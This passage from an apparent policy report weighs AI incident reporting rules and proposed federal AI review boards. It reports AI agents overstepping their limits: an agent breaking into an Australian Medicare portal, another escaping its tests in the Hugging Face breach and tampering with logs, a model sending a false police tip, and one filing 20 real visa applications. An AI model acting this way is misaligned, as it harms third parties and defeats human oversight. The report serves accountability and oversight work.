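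The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate.

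It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A company that could be fined also has more reason to guard its answers to a regulator than it would in a no-fault investigation.

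### Late notice in Australia

A report can also come too late to be much use. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI knew by August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a general public inbox. It later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

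A 72-hour deadline would deal with that kind of delay if the law covered the incident, but it would not help when the developer notices late. In July, a model from the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so a deadline that starts at discovery would barely have shortened it, though better monitoring might have.

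### The federal work of October 2026

After Anthropic disclosed several such episodes in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It can demand reports but would need another agency's powers or a new law to punish a company that failed to report.

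The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not those in which outside attackers trick an agent into misbehaving.

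The definition would cover the Hugging Face breach. It also seems to fit a case in which Anthropic told one of its models to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The case involved no hacking and the department processed none of the applications, but the model had left its test and acted on a live government system.

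The guidance also covers near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had included them too, and noted that nobody had yet agreed on what an AI "incident" was. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes, strengthen their controls before restarting, and notify the government. These steps would produce much of the evidence that an investigator needs. However, the federal practices, though broad, are optional, and the binding state laws don't cover most of the incidents so far.

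### What GovAI would change

GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, since the present rules can leave out an escape that a company stops in time. It also recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that no customer had ever used, and a reporting scheme built around released products would not cover the next such attack.

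Its recommendation on more reliable attribution of agents addresses the five days in which Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. If investigators could trace an agent to its operator, a victim could report the attack to the right company even if that company had not noticed it.

GovAI would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that investigators would no longer depend on an invitation like the one OpenAI gave METR. It would also specify what data developers must preserve. A right to request transcripts is of little use if the company has already deleted them, and the tampering in July shows that the original logs also need protection from the agents.

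GovAI's last two recommendations are to try out safe harbors and to add follow-up that the CSRB lacked. Safe harbors are legal promises that information reported in good faith will not be used, or not fully used, against whoever reports it. For follow-up, GovAI would make developers plan how to fix the failures, have someone check that they did, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

The main argument against broad duties is that they are expensive and legally risky. METR's inquiry took three people and about $400,000 of computing to study part of one week. If every foreseeable risk of an escape counts as a near miss, companies that run thousands of agents could have many near misses to sort through, and the authority receiving the reports would need a far larger staff than the CSRB had. GovAI's plan limits the cost of investigations by reserving them for serious cases. Reports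 of lesser events could be short, like those aviation staff send to NASA, but a company would still have to monitor its agents closely enough to write them.

The legal risk is harder to avoid. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which are the same facts a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want. Criminal charges look unlikely for now because, as Fischer and Presta explain, the main US computer-crime law requires intentional access and an agent acting alone leaves no clear culprit, but civil suits are still possible. A company that expects one may report as little as the law allows, and a broader reporting duty gives it more to be careful about.

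OpenAI disclosed, apparently without any safe harbor, that one of its teams had seen warning signs in May, which was damaging to the company. By the time it did so, its victim had gone public and other executives were demanding answers. OpenAI faced less outside pressure when it discovered the Australian breach, and the government did not learn of it for about a month.

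## Proposals for an AI incident review board, tested against the record

The CSRB had no subpoena power and no statute of its own, and METR could investigate OpenAI only on OpenAI's terms. In 2026, members of Congress proposed new boards for AI, at least one of which would have more power and a firmer legal basis. The proposed boards are modeled on the NTSB, which people had wanted to copy for software long before the Hugging Face breach.

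### How the idea of an NTSB for AI developed

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. By the time Biden ordered the CSRB's creation in 2021, Senator Mark Warner was calling for similar panels on cyberattacks, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a fuller case by comparing how health care, transport and cybersecurity learn from failures. Voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Transport had boards that looked for root causes. In cybersecurity, the US government was moving from voluntary standards to mandatory reporting.

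AI had no equivalent of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Two public databases tried to collect AI incidents of every kind, relying on people to submit press reports. One held 547 incidents by September 2023, and the other held more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. They classified harm differently, so researchers could not easily combine them. Press reports can also establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without explaining why.

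Dixon and Frase recommended requiring the organizations best placed to know of an incident to report it, accepting voluntary reports of incidents the requirement did not cover, and letting the public and journalists submit reports. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend safety measures. The agency would need the reports to find cases, but they would seldom be enough to explain what went wrong.

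They based the case for this agency on the transport boards. The writers who drew most closely on the CSRB's own record, such as Herr, Wheeler and Rosenzweig, were writing about cybersecurity. That record may be more relevant to AI than the NTSB's, because AI developers are more like the software companies the CSRB dealt with than like airlines.

The CSET proposal covered a very broad range of AI incidents. Its examples included an eating-disorder charity's chatbot that gave bad advice, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. One board would struggle to keep experts on all of these. But the proposal left out near misses, because Dixon and Frase defined an incident as an event in which somebody suffered harm.

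### The bills of 2026

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. He argued that the public was learning about AI-enabled attacks "piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions.

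| | CSRB | Markey's board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Officials and industry staff, all part-time | Five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, with at most three from one party |
| Evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Power to subpoena witnesses |
| Subjects | Cyber incidents that the Secretary or the president assigned | AI agents' hacks of federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain, gaps in federal regulation |
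| Staff | Five | Technical staff, including engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts |
| Fault | A founding principle against "finger-pointing" | No finding of legal fault or liability |

The membership rules are the same as the NTSB's, including the limit of three members from one party. Senate confirmation would also make candidates' ties to AI companies public before they took their seats, whereas the CSRB never said which members had recused themselves from the Microsoft review.

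The no-fault rule would separate the board's work from regulation and enforcement, but it would not by itself keep the board's findings out of court. A report can describe a missed warning in enough detail for a plaintiff to use, even if it doesn't contain the word "liable". Congress dealt with this for the NTSB by making its reports inadmissible in damages suits, and an AI board would need a similar provision for companies to speak freely to it.

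In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* on a bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board, which came during that month's run of outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. There is a good case for having one board review both cyber and AI incidents. The Hugging Face breach was an intrusion into a company's servers, which CSRB members would have known how to study, but its causes included how OpenAI had trained and tested its models.

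Warner has also proposed a board for AI. His bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The Secretary and the directors of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and CISA would each choose at least one member. This is closer to the CSRB's design than to the NTSB's, because the officials who choose the members run agencies whose own work might come under review. The board would address AI risks in general rather than reconstruct particular failures.

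Other lawmakers would rather regulate developers directly. In November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would make companies publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). That month, 26 House members also formed an AI safety caucus. They plan to respond to incidents by bringing together developers, independent experts and officials to brief Congress (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Such briefings could be quick, but lawmakers would hear mainly what the developer chose to tell them.

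Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Geller (2026), in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress*, expects them to push harder on AI security. That makes a vote on a board more likely. President Trump could still veto the bill, and Smalley describes his White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. A board that cannot write rules might meet less resistance than the SAFE AI Act, and seven of the caucus's 26 founders are Republicans, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

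### Which incidents a board could take

Markey's board would mainly review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the board's authority over the July breach would depend on whether the platform counts as critical infrastructure. US law defines that term as systems so vital that their loss would seriously weaken the country's security, economy or public health. The government lists information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, but a site for sharing models is a doubtful case. The board's power to study near misses would not clearly cover the breach either, because it applies to narrowly averted hacks and this one succeeded.

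The board's authority over the AI supply chain fits better. Developers build products from models and datasets they download from Hugging Face, so an intruder who controlled its servers could in principle tamper with what they receive. The board could probably have opened a case on that ground, but it might have had trouble getting the most important evidence. OpenAI could have resisted questions about its training methods, or about the warning its staff missed in May, by arguing that these matters had little to do with the supply chain.

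Three other incidents of 2026 fall outside the main trigger. The Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent broke into belongs to Australia's government. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to a city's police. The 20 visa applications did reach a US federal system, but the model filed them without hacking anything. Still, in each case a model did something on a live system that its developer had not intended, and a board studying why this keeps happening would learn from all three.

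A better trigger would depend on what the agent did rather than whose computer it reached. The definition of "control incident" in the October 2026 federal guidance would work. It would cover many minor events, so the board would also need the NTSB's freedom to choose a few to investigate.

The CSRB's trigger was wider than Markey's in one respect, because an incident did not have to affect critical infrastructure. If the board had still had members in July, the Secretary of Homeland Security could have assigned it the Hugging Face breach, but the board could not have taken up the case on its own. Johnson says Markey's board would "coordinate" with the Secretary of Commerce. If that came to mean getting the Secretary's consent for each case, the new board would also be unable to start a review on its own.

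The bipartisan bill's coverage depends largely on how its sponsors define an incident. A definition based on outages could exclude the Hugging Face breach, in which intruders stole data but the platform's customers kept their service, unlike Microsoft's email users in November.

### Whether a statute would have prevented the dismissal

A statute could have prevented a Secretary from dismissing the members by memo, as happened in January 2025, by requiring that the president appoint them and the Senate confirm them. A department head cannot dismiss such appointees. Even DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have kept the board inside the department, required that the Secretary "shall establish" it, so a Secretary who left it empty for years would have been neglecting a legal duty.

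A statute gives much less protection against a president. Under the NTSB's law, the president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, before his term ended, and Brown sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court agreed to reconsider a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to remove members of independent agencies. In September 2025, it let Trump keep Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, out of office while it considered her case. An official with legal protection can therefore lose the job immediately and spend many months trying to get it back, and an investigation may be over by then.

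The president can also leave seats empty by nominating nobody. If Markey's bill became law in 2027, the first five nominations would be up to the president whose administration dismissed the CSRB. A Democratic Senate could reject his nominees but could not nominate anyone itself.

Congress can more easily protect the investigation itself. The NTSB kept working after Brown left because it had other members and hundreds of employees. A permanent CSRB staff with its own budget could have kept the Salt Typhoon evidence and continued the interviews after January 20. The board might still have lacked enough members to approve a final report. A law could address that by requiring the staff to publish, by a fixed deadline, the facts they had collected, even if no one was in office to vote on the causes.

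### Objections specific to AI

At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, 2026, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how useful a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by the time it applied. A review board has a similar problem, since an NTSB investigation can take two years, and by then a developer may have withdrawn the model that caused the incident.

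But a board studies incidents that have already happened, so it does not have to predict what future models will be like. Several of the failures behind the Hugging Face breach, such as the impossible tasks and the missed warning in May, could recur with any model, so a report on them would still be useful to a company that had since replaced all its models. Speed matters more for findings about a model's behavior, and METR showed that investigators can publish some of those in about five weeks. The NTSB issues urgent recommendations before an investigation ends, and an AI board could do the same.

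The worry that nobody will be able to trace the cause is harder to answer. An AI model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no single one is a faulty part that an investigator could examine like a cracked turbine blade. METR and Redwood learned a lot from the agents' written reasoning, but that isn't a complete record of what drives a model, and they could not run the main model again to test their explanations.

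Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the hearing that the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people had built the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He was arguing for holding companies to existing legal standards of care, but his point also suggests that a board could find much of what it needs in ordinary evidence such as emails, test plans and interviews. The CSRB explained most of the Microsoft intrusion without learning how the intruders got the key.

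Where an investigation depends on the model itself, the evidence has to be preserved. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would mainly require developers to be able to slow down or shut off dangerous systems. It would also require them to report incidents and keep a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and operating records for investigators, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers can meet both requirements by locking a model away, as OpenAI did, without destroying it. But a board would need an explicit right to have such a model run under controlled conditions, as the NTSB decides how to test wreckage, because the power to subpoena witnesses would not include that right.

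Much of this evidence would be useful to rivals, who would like to see a developer's training methods, or to hackers, who could use a full account of how agents got out of a test. The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to limit what a board publishes than to limit what it sees. The CSRB worked with classified material. Investigators can also work in the company's offices, as METR's team did, which avoids creating a second copy of the weights that spies could steal. An official board, rather than the company, would decide what to redact.

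A shortage of independent experts may be the most serious practical problem. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach relied on three people, whose organizations depend on AI companies for access to models. The staff Johnson lists for Markey's board could explain how an intruder moved through a network, but they might not know how to find out why a model had learned to cheat. The board would also need people who study training and model behavior, and it would have to compete with the companies it investigates to hire them.

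The NTSB's party system offers a partial solution. An AI board could use engineers from the developer and its competitors to help establish the facts, then exclude them from the analysis. That would improve on the CSRB, where industry staff helped reach the conclusions. It would work only if the board had enough of its own experts to notice when an outside engineer was biasing the investigation.

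Republicans and industry groups at the December hearing argued that the government was not using the laws it already had. Chilson wanted the FTC to pursue AI companies for deceptive practices, and Burlison pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft. A board could duplicate some of this work and make companies answer the same questions twice. The duplication would be obvious for some kinds of AI, since the federal road-safety agency already investigates crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

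A review board would duplicate less of other investigators' work in cases where agents escape from tests. Charges under the computer-fraud law look unlikely, and the FTC could establish that a company had misled its customers without investigating why its agents behaved as they did. Lawsuits uncover facts, but the parties can settle and keep those facts private.

The greater difficulty is that enforcement and investigation can interfere with each other. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making AI developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. If Congress did that, an engineer who might otherwise explain a mistake to a review board would have good reason to stay silent. A no-fault rule would not help unless it also kept the engineer's statements from prosecutors. Congress could adopt both criminal liability and a review board, but it would have to decide whether the criminal inquiry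 or the board's goes first. In transport, the NTSB's inquiry goes first unless officials suspect a crime. Under a law like Hawley's, officials could suspect a crime in almost every serious AI hack, so the board would rarely go first.
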